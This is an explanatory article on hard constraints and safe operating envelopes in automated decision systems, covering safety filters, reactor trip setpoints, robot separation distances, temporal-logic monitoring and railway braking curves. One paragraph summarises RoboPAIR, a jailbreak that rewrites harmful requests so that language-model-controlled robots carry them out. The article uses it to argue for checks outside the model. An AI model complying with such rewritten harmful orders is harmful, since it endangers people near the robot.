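# Hard constraints and safe operating envelopes for automated decision systems

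## What a hard constraint is and where it acts

A hard constraint is a limit that an automated system enforces on every decision, so that no gain in performance can justify a violation. A soft constraint is a limit that the system or a person may exceed, but doing so has a consequence, such as a penalty in a calculation or a warning on a screen. Hard constraints are much older than computers. For example, the safety valve on a steam boiler opens at a set pressure regardless of what the stoker is trying to do. Today a neural network often makes the decisions, and nobody can fully predict what it will do in a new situation. Engineers can still let it decide if something else enforces the limit.

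Such limits apply to four kinds of quantity:

- Load: a crane's capacity limiter measures the weight on the hook and the reach of the boom, and stops any movement that would take the crane past its rated capacity.
- Speed: train protection equipment compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and applies the brakes if the driver does not slow down.
- State: a reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when the measured temperature reaches the trip setpoint, a value that lies inside the true limit to allow for error and delay.
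- Action: an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, refuses a dose above a set maximum.

Hospital pumps often have both kinds of constraint. As Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020) explain in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, a "smart" pump holds a library of drugs with their dose ranges. A soft stop warns the nurse that a dose is outside the expected range, and the nurse can override it without changing anything. A hard stop blocks the infusion until someone reprograms the pump.

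### The control loop and the enforcer

An automated system works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, and software turns the measurements into an estimate of the state, meaning the variables that suffice to predict what happens next (position and speed for a car, temperature and pressure for a reactor). The primary controller, which is the component that normally decides, takes this estimate and proposes an action. Actuators such as motors, valves and brakes carry the action out. The state changes, and the sensors measure again. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write one turn of the loop as

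xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the action, and dₖ is the disturbance, which covers everything the model f leaves out, such as wind, worn motors, and modeling errors.

The enforcer sits between the primary controller and the actuators, and it can block, change or replace the action the controller proposes. Hsu and colleagues write it as a function φ(x, u) of the state x and the proposed action u. If u belongs to the set of actions that keep the system safe starting from x, then φ(x, u) = u. Otherwise φ returns another action from that set. Engineers call an enforcer for continuous control a safety filter and one for discrete choices a shield, and some designs hand control to a simpler, verified backup controller. In each case, the enforcer checks every command before it reaches the actuators, and developers can retrain the primary controller without changing the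 enforcer.

The enforcer often has to run faster than the component it checks. *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of π0, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. π0 predicts 50 actions at a time. At 50 actions per second, it carries out 25 of them before planning again, so for half a second new camera images don't change what the robot does. If someone reaches into the workspace in that time, a faster layer has to protect them by checking each command before it reaches the motors.

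### Three things called a constraint

People who build learned controllers use "constraint" to mean a penalty in training, a rule the model has learned to follow, or a check outside the model. The difference matters when a manufacturer claims that a machine "cannot" do something.

Penalties belong to reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error towards a higher reward. The designer gives each unsafe event a cost c and asks the training procedure to maximise reward while the expected total cost of a run stays within a budget d:

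E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

The E stands for an average over many runs. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01. A controller that collides once in every hundred runs satisfies the constraint exactly, but the constraint doesn't protect a person who is in the way on that run. Gao and colleagues add that training enforces the budget only approximately, so even the average can exceed it. Penalties are still useful because they reduce the number of unsafe proposals. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, controllers that learned from reward alone scored well but violated the safety constraints, while methods with an adaptive penalty stayed within their budgets fairly consistently.

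A learned rule sits in the model's weights. If a language model controls a robot, for instance, developers may train it to refuse harmful orders. Gao and colleagues describe RoboPAIR, an attack that rewrites harmful requests so that such models carry them out. Researchers tried it on a self-driving language model, a wheeled robot running GPT-4o and a commercial four-legged robot, and its success rate often reached 100%. Those models are old by now, and results from deliberate attacks don't show how often the rule would fail in ordinary use. But the weakness does not depend on the model's age, because the rule and the decision come from the same network, and an input that corrupts the decision can also corrupt the rule.

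A check outside the model tests each action just before it happens, so its result does not depend on the model's average behavior, and a cleverly worded instruction does not change what it computes. Only this kind of check is a hard constraint in the sense defined above. It must act on every decision and have the authority to block it. A plan checker that approves a robot's whole plan in advance is also outside the model, but it cannot respond if a cup slips or a person walks in after the approval. An alarm may run continuously, but it does not stop a dangerous command from reaching the motor.

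Machinery law has long put limits in this position. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2026) gives the stop control priority over the start controls. The operating mode an operator selects overrides all other modes except the emergency stop. If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must not start or must stop.

An enforcer can be a mechanical device, a relay or a program. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of the proposal that led to this regulation, listed overspeed limitation devices, software that ensures safety functions, and safety components that use machine learning. An enforcer that uses machine learning brings back some of the uncertainty it is meant to contain. Gao and colleagues would ask for separate evidence of its calibration, coverage and timing.

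### Operating envelope, operational design domain and safe state

The operating envelope is the set of combinations of load, speed, state and action within which a system may operate. Whether one value is safe depends on the others. A weight that a crane lifts easily close to its base can tip it over at full reach, and a train speed that is fine a kilometre before a stop signal is far too high at a hundred metres. A system can also be within its limits now but unable to avoid breaking them later. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. An enforcer therefore has to keep the system in the safe set, the states from which it can stay within the limits for all future time under the stated assumptions.

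Those assumptions include the operational design domain, the specified conditions under which an automated system is intended to operate. The envelope limits what the machine does, while the design domain describes its surroundings. For a delivery drone, a top speed of 15 metres per second would belong to the envelope and a maximum wind of 10 metres per second to the design domain. Similarly, driverless taxis can operate without human supervision only in certain places and conditions.

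According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety guarantee establishes the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. They say it is a misreading to object that hard constraints promise absolute safety, which no engineer can deliver. The engineer writes the conditions down in the design domain. They can be a bound (the wind never exceeds 10 metres per second) or a probability distribution. With a bound, the guarantee covers every wind up to that value. A guarantee based on a distribution allows a small chance of failure even when all the assumptions hold, which Hsu and colleagues find acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car.

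A more practical objection is that tight limits make machines useless, like a robot that avoids collisions by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The problem is real, and it explains why so much of the technical work goes into making the safe set as large as possible.

When the enforcer intervenes, or when conditions leave the design domain, the system needs somewhere to go. The safe state is the condition it is brought to after an intervention: stopped, de-energised, holding altitude. Stopping is the usual choice in a factory, but Gao and colleagues point out that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and that cutting the power can release a load. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, accordingly has three categories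 of stop:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The Machinery Regulation requires that a power failure not cause a machine to drop or throw a piece it is holding. So the designer has to choose the safe state for each machine, and sometimes for each phase of its work.

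### Faults, and functions that are not good enough

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly and in time. A guard rail contributes to safety, but not to functional safety; a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses it contributes to both. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, set out how the industrial standards treat the subject. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and the developer must demonstrate that it is acceptably low. They express the risk as a product of four factors:

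rate of hazardous behaviour × probability that it leads to a critical event × probability that nothing can then control the event × probability of severe harm if nothing does

In a hypothetical example, a controller misbehaves once in 1,000 hours, one misbehaviour in ten becomes critical, one critical event in ten is uncontrollable, and half of those cause severe harm. This gives 5 severe harms per million hours. An enforcer reduces the share of critical events that are uncontrollable, without changing how often the controller misbehaves. If it cuts that share from one in ten to one in a thousand, the rate falls to 5 severe harms per 100 million hours.

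Safety standards for road vehicles separate two sources of hazardous behaviour. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed sensor, a broken wire or a flipped memory cell. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough. For example, a camera system with no faults may fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side because its training data contained hardly any examples of one.

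Self-tests and duplicate parts are good at finding faults but do little about an inadequate function, since two healthy copies of the same network will both miss the lorry. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about health monitors in robots, which can detect stale data or an overheating processor but raise no alarm when the robot picks up the wrong cup. An enforcer checks the proposed action regardless of why the primary controller went wrong, so it can cover both faults and inadequate functions, but only as long as its information about the situation is correct.

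### Why testing is not enough

Testing alone can build enough trust in a learned controller in what Hess and colleagues call a closed environment, where the designer can list all the situations in advance. A public road is an open environment. Pedestrians, weather, other drivers and broken infrastructure combine in more ways than anyone can write down, so the specification stays incomplete. Developers can keep adding the cases they discover, as ISO 21448 calls for, but they cannot know when they have found the last one. The problem is worse for a learned controller because much of its behaviour comes from its training data rather than a written specification. The dangerous cases are the rarest and most expensive to collect, and the data becomes less representative as the world changes.

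If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A robot that performs a task perfectly 50 times may still fail nearly 6% of the time. Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a developer would need n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

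Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that their death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with a reasonable chance of detecting the difference. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Testing for less severe events takes far less driving. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

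Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, puts the reduction at 68% for crashes that a person would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. At least one company therefore now has the statistical case on injuries that looked remote in 2016. Waymo does not yet have one on deaths, which it does not report separately because it still lacks the miles for a statistically significant comparison.

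Even the good figures became available after the cars were carrying passengers, and they combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and it uses other methods to decide whether to release a new version. Few other industries could collect this much evidence. A chemical plant with one reactor of its kind, for example, will never have the equivalent of 271 million miles of driving.

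Hess and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor learned controllers continuously while they run and intervene when conditions depart from what the design assumed. Developers then need to prove that an enforcer, a component much smaller than the network, keeps the system within its limits whatever the network proposes. They don't have to prove that the network itself behaves well in every situation on the road. Mathematical proof is a realistic aim for a component of that size. However, their analysis assumes that the enforcer knows the state of the system and the position of every obstacle exactly. On a real road that knowledge comes from cameras, radar and often more neural networks, and for these the evidence is still largely statistical.

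## How limits are derived and written down

An enforcer compares a value with a limit that engineers have to choose before the system runs. They start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to a number that a machine can check. At each step they add a margin for what they don't know, so the final number can fall well short of the point at which anything would break.

### From a possible harm to a safety limit

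Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the system could hurt someone and judge how severe and how likely each one is. No enforcer can make up for a gap in this list. Hess and colleagues point out that a safety filter keeps the system out of the states its designers have identified as harmful, and that identifying those states is a separate task.

For each hazard, the developer needs a rate of severe harm that counts as acceptable, usually taken from a standard or a regulation, and has to show that the system stays below it:

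R × E × U × S ≤ A

The left side is the product of the four risk factors introduced earlier: the rate of hazardous behaviour (R), exposure (E), uncontrollability (U) and severity (S). A is the acceptable rate. An enforcer reduces U, retraining the primary controller can reduce R, a fence that keeps people away reduces E, and a lower top speed reduces S.

The formula also gives the reliability the enforcer needs. In the earlier example, R was 0.001 per hour, E was 0.1 and S was 0.5. If the acceptable rate is one severe harm in 100 million hours, U can be at most 0.00000001 / (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0002, so the enforcer may fail in no more than one of every 5,000 critical events. Hess and colleagues add that a safety filter could reduce U to zero only if its designers knew every possible disturbance, so in practice some risk remains.

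No sensor can measure a rate of harm, so engineers look for a physical quantity that they can measure and that is linked to the harm. In a nuclear plant, the harm is a release of radioactive material, and the barriers against it include the metal tubes around the fuel and the wall of the reactor vessel. Each barrier fails beyond some temperature or pressure. Engineers find this damage limit by testing and calculation, then set the safety limit below it because materials vary and calculations contain errors. For instance, if a barrier starts to weaken at 400 °C, the safety limit might be 380 °C.

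US nuclear law is a good model for the remaining steps because it gives each of them a name. The rule is 10 CFR 50.36, and eCFR's *Technical specifications*, its text in the online federal code, requires every reactor licence to include a set of limits and conditions called technical specifications. Four kinds matter most here:

- A safety limit protects a barrier by limiting an important process variable, such as temperature. If the reactor exceeds it, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and wait for its permission to restart.
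- A limiting safety system setting is the value at which automatic protection acts, in other words the trip setpoint. The operator must choose it so that the protection corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds the safety limit.
- A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of performance the equipment may have while the reactor runs. If a required pump is out of order, for example, the operator must shut down or take the remedial steps that the specifications permit.
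- A surveillance requirement is a test, calibration or inspection to confirm that the equipment still works and the plant is within its limits.

A nuclear plant's operating limits come from its safety analysis, a study of how the plant would behave in an accident. In the NRC's example, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the technical specifications will limit pressure to 1,325. The operator may not run the plant above that pressure because the analysis doesn't cover accidents that start there. An assumption made to simplify the calculation can therefore become a restriction on the plant. Part 53, a newer part of the federal code, ties operating limits directly to safety functions by calling for limits on anything that could, if exceeded, stop the plant from performing a function it needs for safety.

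The physical limit can also be a property of the human body. For robots that may touch people, the international standard ISO 10218-2:2025 lists maximum forces and pressures for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the limits differ between contact that traps a body part and contact that lets the person recoil. The company that installs the robot must then measure the forces and pressures of contact.

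### From the safety limit to the trip setpoint

Protection that acted at 380 °C would act too late. A sensor takes time to respond, relays and valves take time to move, and the temperature keeps rising meanwhile. The sensor may also be reading too low. Suppose that the temperature can rise by 2 °C per second and that the protection needs 3 seconds to stop the rise. Suppose also that the sensor can be wrong by 4 °C and can drift by another 2 °C between calibrations. Engineers can combine the two sensor terms in two ways:

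| Step | Adding the terms | Root sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 380 °C | 380 °C |
| Rise during the response (2 × 3) | −6 °C | −6 °C |
| Sensor error and drift | −(4 + 2) = −6 °C | −√(4² + 2²) ≈ −4.5 °C |
| Trip setpoint | 368 °C | about 369.5 °C |

The value after the second row, 374 °C, corresponds to what nuclear engineers call the analytical limit, the true temperature by which the safety analysis assumes protection has started to act. The gap between this limit and the setpoint allows for instrument error.

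Adding the terms allows for a sensor that has its largest error and its largest drift at the same time and in the same direction. The root sum of squares treats the two as random and independent, so that they rarely reach their extremes together. If that assumption is wrong, a setpoint of 369.5 °C is too high. With both errors at their maximum, the true temperature would be 375.5 °C when the protection acted and 381.5 °C three seconds later, which is over the safety limit. The 6 °C for the response time stays outside the square root because a delay always changes the temperature in the same direction.

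The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard that permits both methods. Engineers may combine random, independent errors statistically, and they can add errors that are not random or that depend on one another. Each random term must cover 95% of the errors with 95% confidence, where the confidence level accounts for the limited number of instruments tested. If engineers have too few measurements for this estimate, they use a value that should bound the error and record why they chose it.

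Adding an instrument's drift over several periods can give a much larger figure than taking the root sum of squares. Suppose a manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range per six months, and the plant calibrates the instrument every 24 months. Adding the drift for the four periods gives 1%, while the root sum of squares gives 0.5%. On a range of 400 °C, these are 4 °C and 2 °C. Adding is right for a sensor that drifts steadily in one direction, and the root sum of squares is right for one whose drift in each period is independent of its drift in the others. According to the NRC, its staff and the industry discussed for years which method to use.

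Whether a large estimate of drift is cautious depends on how it is used. When engineers calculate the setpoint, a large estimate is cautious because it leaves more room below the limit. But technicians also use the estimate to check whether an instrument has drifted more than expected, and there a small estimate is more cautious because a wide tolerance could hide a sensor that is starting to fail.

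The equipment then has to be set to the calculated value. The NRC reports that after plant operators set up formal programmes to evaluate their setpoints, they found that the values in their calibration procedures conflicted with the engineering calculations. As a result, some plants may have operated outside the limits in their technical specifications. These specifications are part of the licence, so an operator needs the NRC's approval to change a safety limit.

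### Limits that depend on each other

A limit can be a single number when a variable is dangerous on its own, but it needs to be a curve or a formula when the danger comes from a combination of values.

Aircraft designers draw such a curve on a diagram of speed against load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. The load factor is 1 in level flight and rises when the aircraft turns or pulls up. The most lift the wings can produce before they stall grows with the square of the speed. A light aircraft might stall at 60 knots in level flight and have a structural limit of 3.8. At 90 knots its wings can reach a load factor of only (90/60)² = 2.25, so they stall before they are overloaded. At 150 knots they could reach 6.25, which exceeds the structural limit. The two limits meet at 60 × √3.8, or about 117 knots. Below that speed an enforcer has to prevent a stall,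 and above it the enforcer has to keep the load factor from exceeding 3.8. A vertical line at the maximum permitted speed closes the diagram on the right.

A crane has a similar curve of load against radius. In a simplified case, a crane with a capacity of 50 tonne-metres can lift 10 tonnes at a radius of 5 metres, 5 tonnes at 10 metres and 2.5 tonnes at 20 metres. Real load charts are less regular, since the strength of the boom or rope may set the limit at short radii, and the boom's own weight uses up some of the capacity at longer ones. Replacing the chart with a flat limit of 2.5 tonnes would be safe everywhere, but it would waste three quarters of the crane's capacity at 5 metres.

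For robots near people, the speed of the robot determines how far away a person has to be. The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the full name of the standard that includes ISO 10218-2, has since absorbed it, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the formula is now in a binding annex. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, write the original version as

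Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Sₚ is the protective separation distance, and the robot has to slow down or stop if a person comes closer than this. The terms on the right are:

- Sₕ: the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, at an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second unless the system measures the actual speed
- Sᵣ: the distance the robot covers during its reaction time, before it starts to brake
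- Sₛ: the distance the robot covers while braking
- C: how far a hand or another part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it
- Z_d: the error in the measured position of the person
- Z_r: the error in the measured position of the robot

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, and a minimum distance of 0.25 metres, which here takes the place of the last three terms. Their values give the following distances:

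| Robot speed | Person (Sₕ) | Robot reacting (Sᵣ) | Robot braking (Sₛ) | Minimum distance | Total (Sₚ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.24 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0.25 m | 0.49 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.08 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 0.30 m | 0.80 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

The person's movement is the largest term at every nonzero robot speed in the table, because the formula treats the person as walking straight toward the robot until it stops. Better brakes therefore reduce both the distance the robot travels and the time the person has to approach.

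An enforcer usually needs the formula the other way round. It measures the distance d and has to know how fast the robot may move towards the person. Parma and colleagues give the solution, in which vₕ is the person's speed, a the braking deceleration and T the reaction time:

v_max = √(vₕ² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − vₕ

At a distance of 1 metre, the robot may move at 0.56 metres per second. At 0.49 metres it must already be standing still.

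### Limits that are too tight or too loose

A tight limit can disrupt normal operation. Suppose the reactor in the example normally runs at 360 °C, with random fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 3 °C. If the protection system takes one independent reading an hour, a setpoint of 368 °C shuts the reactor down unnecessarily about every 11 days. At 369.5 °C, this happens about every 54 days. No operator would accept either rate, so the plant would have to run cooler and produce less. Shutting down may also create risks. The US rule for fuel reprocessing plants makes an exception to the duty to shut down when doing so would further reduce the margin of safety.

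Robots lose time for the same reason. Integrators, the companies that install robots, often choose one constant speed that would be safe in the worst collision possible at that workplace. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* identifies this practice as a cause of longer cycle times. Varying the speed with distance from the person is better but can still be very cautious. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot doing a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. With the standard speed formula, the robot ran at 15% of its normal speed on average and completed 41 rounds. A controller that also took the person's measured acceleration into account completed 994 rounds, partly because it could steer around the person. However, it strayed far from the planned path, which in a real factory might take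 the robot into a fixture or a wall.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, looked for the best size of a protective field, the area in which a laser scanner stops the robot if someone enters. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people on their way to somewhere else walk through it and stop the robot. A small field causes fewer stops, but the separation formula then forces the robot to move more slowly. They calculate the lost time as

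cₛ × λ + cₚ × (1 − v/v_nom)

Here λ is the rate of stops, cₛ the time lost per stop, v the speed that the field permits, v_nom the normal speed, and cₚ the time lost by running slowly. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts. The team replayed these movements against each field that met the separation formula and recommended the one with the smallest loss. In one robot cell the safety distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9% on average across two cells at two companies. The trial was small, and non-disclosure agreements prevented the team from publishing the full data. The method is sound in one important respect, because the camera plays no part in stopping the robot. A camera error leads to a poor recommendation, which a safety engineer then reviews, but the protection itself stays intact.

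The team could not persuade any other company to take part, partly because any change to an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment. In an earlier survey of German integrators, which Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% said that safety standards limit their robots' performance, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a robot cell already in operation. An overly tight limit can therefore stay in place for years after people notice it.

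Better information can sometimes relax a limit without adding risk. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that robots keep the same distance from a driverless cart as from a person, because most sensors cannot tell the two apart. They propose a shorter distance for carts and use thermal cameras to recognise people up to 4 metres away. The shorter distance is safe only if the camera never mistakes a person for a cart, so the analysis has to include that error as a new hazard.

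A limit that is too loose causes no trouble in normal operation, so it is harder to notice. If wear slows the reactor's protection from 3 seconds to 4, a setpoint of 368 °C still looks correct on every display, but in the worst case the temperature would reach 382 °C. Only a response-time test or an accident would reveal the problem. This is a good reason to write surveillance requirements next to the limits and test delays as well as sensors.

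### Stating a limit over time

Many limits also involve time. A motor may exceed its rated current for ten seconds but not for a minute, and a temperature that rises above the setpoint has to come down again soon. Ordinary sentences leave room for doubt about such rules. Does "soon" count from the first high reading or from the last? Signal temporal logic removes the doubt by stating rules about measured signals as formulas. Its main operators, as Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"), each with an optional time interval. The rule that the temperature T must not exceed 380 °C during the next 60 seconds becomes

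G[0,60] (T ≤ 380)

The formula is either true or false for a given recording, but engineers usually also want to know how close it came to failing. They measure this with a robustness value, for which Tumova and colleagues cite Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). For a simple limit, the robustness at one moment is the distance to the limit, here 380 − T. "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval, because the worst moment decides whether the rule holds, and "eventually" takes the largest, because one good moment is enough. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. The robustness is +7 if the temperature peaks at 373 °C and −4 if it peaks at 384 °C.

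Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software tool that performs this calculation on running systems. They show two runs of an ordinary controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run has a robustness of +0.048 and the other of −0.198, so the outputs peaked at 1.052 and 1.298. A pass-or-fail result would not show how narrowly the first run passed. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) adds that a value of exactly zero is inconclusive, because a rule and its opposite would then both have a robustness of zero.

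Limits that depend on each other can be written in the same form. For the robot, the formula is G (d ≥ Sₚ(v)), where Sₚ(v) is the separation distance required at the robot's current speed, and the robustness is the smallest spare distance at any moment, in metres. If a formula combines a temperature and a pressure, the calculation compares degrees with bars, and the result means little unless the engineers first scale each quantity, for instance by its permitted range.

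A rule about a response combines two operators. "Whenever the temperature exceeds 368 °C, it must fall below 360 °C within 30 seconds" becomes

G (T > 368 → F[0,30] (T < 360))

A run can satisfy such a rule without testing the protection. If the temperature never goes above 365 °C, the robustness is at least +3, even though the protection never had to act. Yamaguchi and colleagues deal with this by separating a system's inputs from its outputs, so their tool can report infinite output robustness when the triggering event never happened. The engineer then knows that the run contains no evidence about the response.

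The rule also depends on readings from the next 30 seconds, which a monitor does not yet have. RTAMT rewrites such formulas to refer only to past readings, but the result then arrives 30 seconds late. That delay is acceptable for a test report or an investigation. An enforcer must act before the next command reaches the actuators, so engineers give it rules about present and past values.

Engineers can write the formulas by hand, learn them from examples of good behaviour or translate them from plain English, recently with the help of language models. In each case, someone should compare the formula with the original hazard, because a monitor will apply the formula even if it is wrong. Checking a recording against a formula takes only simple arithmetic. Proving in advance that a system can never break the rule is much harder, and Tumova and colleagues note that no algorithm can do this in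 general for signal temporal logic.

Robustness measures how much margin remains, but not how quickly it is shrinking. When the reactor is at 374 °C, the robustness of its safety limit is +6. If the temperature is rising by 1 °C per hour, the operators have six hours to respond. If it is rising by 2 °C per second and the protection needs 3 seconds to take effect, the protection has to act immediately.

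## Finding the states from which a limit can still be kept

Suppose a vehicle is 8 metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at 6 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared, and the limit is that it must not touch the obstacle. If an enforcer waited until the vehicle was 1 metre away and then braked fully, the vehicle would still hit the obstacle at about 5.1 metres per second. At 1 metre, the vehicle has not yet broken the limit, but it can no longer avoid doing so.

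The enforcer therefore has to know the safe set in advance. For this vehicle, which is an example from Hess and colleagues, finding it takes one line of algebra. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. Here that is v²/10, so the vehicle can avoid the obstacle if its distance d satisfies

d ≥ v²/10

At 6 metres per second, the last braking point is 3.6 metres from the obstacle. The vehicle starts 8 metres away, so it can keep its speed for another 4.4 metres, or 0.73 seconds. At 12 metres per second, it would have to start braking 14.4 metres away, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

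### Invariant sets and Nagumo's condition

A set of states is invariant if a system that starts in the set stays in it forever. If staying there depends on choosing the right actions, the set is control invariant. A safe set must be control invariant and contain no state that breaks a limit.

A system usually has many safe sets. For the vehicle, one consists of all the states in which it is stopped short of the obstacle, since it can stay there. The largest safe set contains every state from which the limit can still be kept, which for the vehicle means every state with d ≥ v²/10. The enforcer has to intervene earlier than necessary if it uses a smaller set.

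To check that a set is invariant, engineers do not have to follow every possible path into the future. Nagumo's theorem, which dates from 1942, reduces the problem to the boundary. Describe the set by a smooth function h that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside, and whose slope is not zero anywhere on the boundary. Under a given controller, the set is invariant if and only if

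ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. A system can only leave the set by crossing the boundary, and this condition means that on the boundary it always moves inwards or along the edge.

For the vehicle, h = d − v²/10. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and braking at a rate b reduces the speed, so

ḣ = −v + vb/5

With full braking, b is 5 and ḣ is zero, so the vehicle moves along the boundary and comes to rest just as it reaches the obstacle. With any weaker braking, ḣ is negative and the vehicle leaves the safe set. Inside the set, away from the boundary, the primary controller can still choose freely. Later sections explain how an enforcer takes over at the boundary or eases the vehicle towards it.

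Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that the theorem has no general counterpart for systems that move in discrete steps. A computer that checks the vehicle ten times a second may find it inside the set at one check and outside at the next, because the vehicle covers 0.6 metres in between. The designer also has to allow for that distance.

### Late brakes and weak brakes

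The last braking point of 3.6 metres assumes that the brakes work instantly and at full strength. If they respond after 0.2 seconds, the vehicle travels another 1.2 metres before it starts to slow down. A wet road might reduce the braking to 3 metres per second squared. The distance needed from 6 metres per second is then:

| Braking | No delay | Delay of 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 3.6 m | 4.8 m |
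| 3 m/s² | 6.0 m | 7.2 m |

The vehicle starts 8 metres away, so it could stop in all four cases if it began braking in time. But if the enforcer assumes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it starts braking 3.6 metres from the obstacle. If the road allows only 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle hits the obstacle at √(6² − 2 × 3 × 3.6), or about 3.8 metres per second, even though the enforcer followed its model correctly.

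*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such a loss of friction from a hidden hazard. Lost friction changes how the vehicle moves, while a hidden hazard only reduces where it is allowed to be. If a pedestrian could step out from behind a van 2 metres in front of the obstacle, the vehicle has to be able to stop 2 metres earlier, so the last braking point moves from 3.6 to 5.6 metres before the obstacle.

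### Braking curves on European railways

Train protection systems such as the European Train Control System (ETCS) use the same calculation in daily service. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) compares ETCS's automatic braking to a parachute, and older systems that react only when a train passes a red signal to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

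The ETCS computer on the train works backwards from the point where the train has to stop to calculate a curve of speed against distance under emergency braking. The curve is made up of pieces of the parabola v²/2a because the deceleration varies with the speed and the slope of the track. Several times a second, the computer calculates how far the train would travel if the emergency brake were triggered now. It adds the speed sensor's largest possible error to the measured speed and allows for the time the brakes need to build up force. The result is the intervention limit, the point at which ETCS brakes without the driver.

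The curve uses a guaranteed deceleration, which is lower than the nominal one:

guaranteed = nominal × K_dry × [K_wet + w(1 − K_wet)]

K_dry allows for variation between brakes on dry rails, and K_wet allows for the loss of grip on wet ones. The weight w is 0 if the calculation assumes wet rails and 1 if it assumes dry ones. In the agency's example of a high-speed train, K_dry is roughly 0.8, K_wet is 0.893 and w is 0, so the guaranteed deceleration is a little over 70% of the nominal value. This K_dry corresponds to a confidence level of 99.9999999%, so on dry rails about one emergency stop in a billion would fall short. The train company supplies the two K factors, and the track manager chooses w and the confidence level.

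At 300 km/h on a 1% downhill slope, ETCS signals the driver to brake 7,513 metres before the stopping point. The driver has 9 seconds, or 750 metres, before the permitted speed begins to fall, and another 4 seconds, or 333 metres, before ETCS intervenes. About 6,430 metres then remain. A train slowing at a constant 1 metre per second squared would stop in 3,472 metres (v²/2a). Much of the difference allows for wet rails, weak brakes, the slope, the delay and error in the measured speed.

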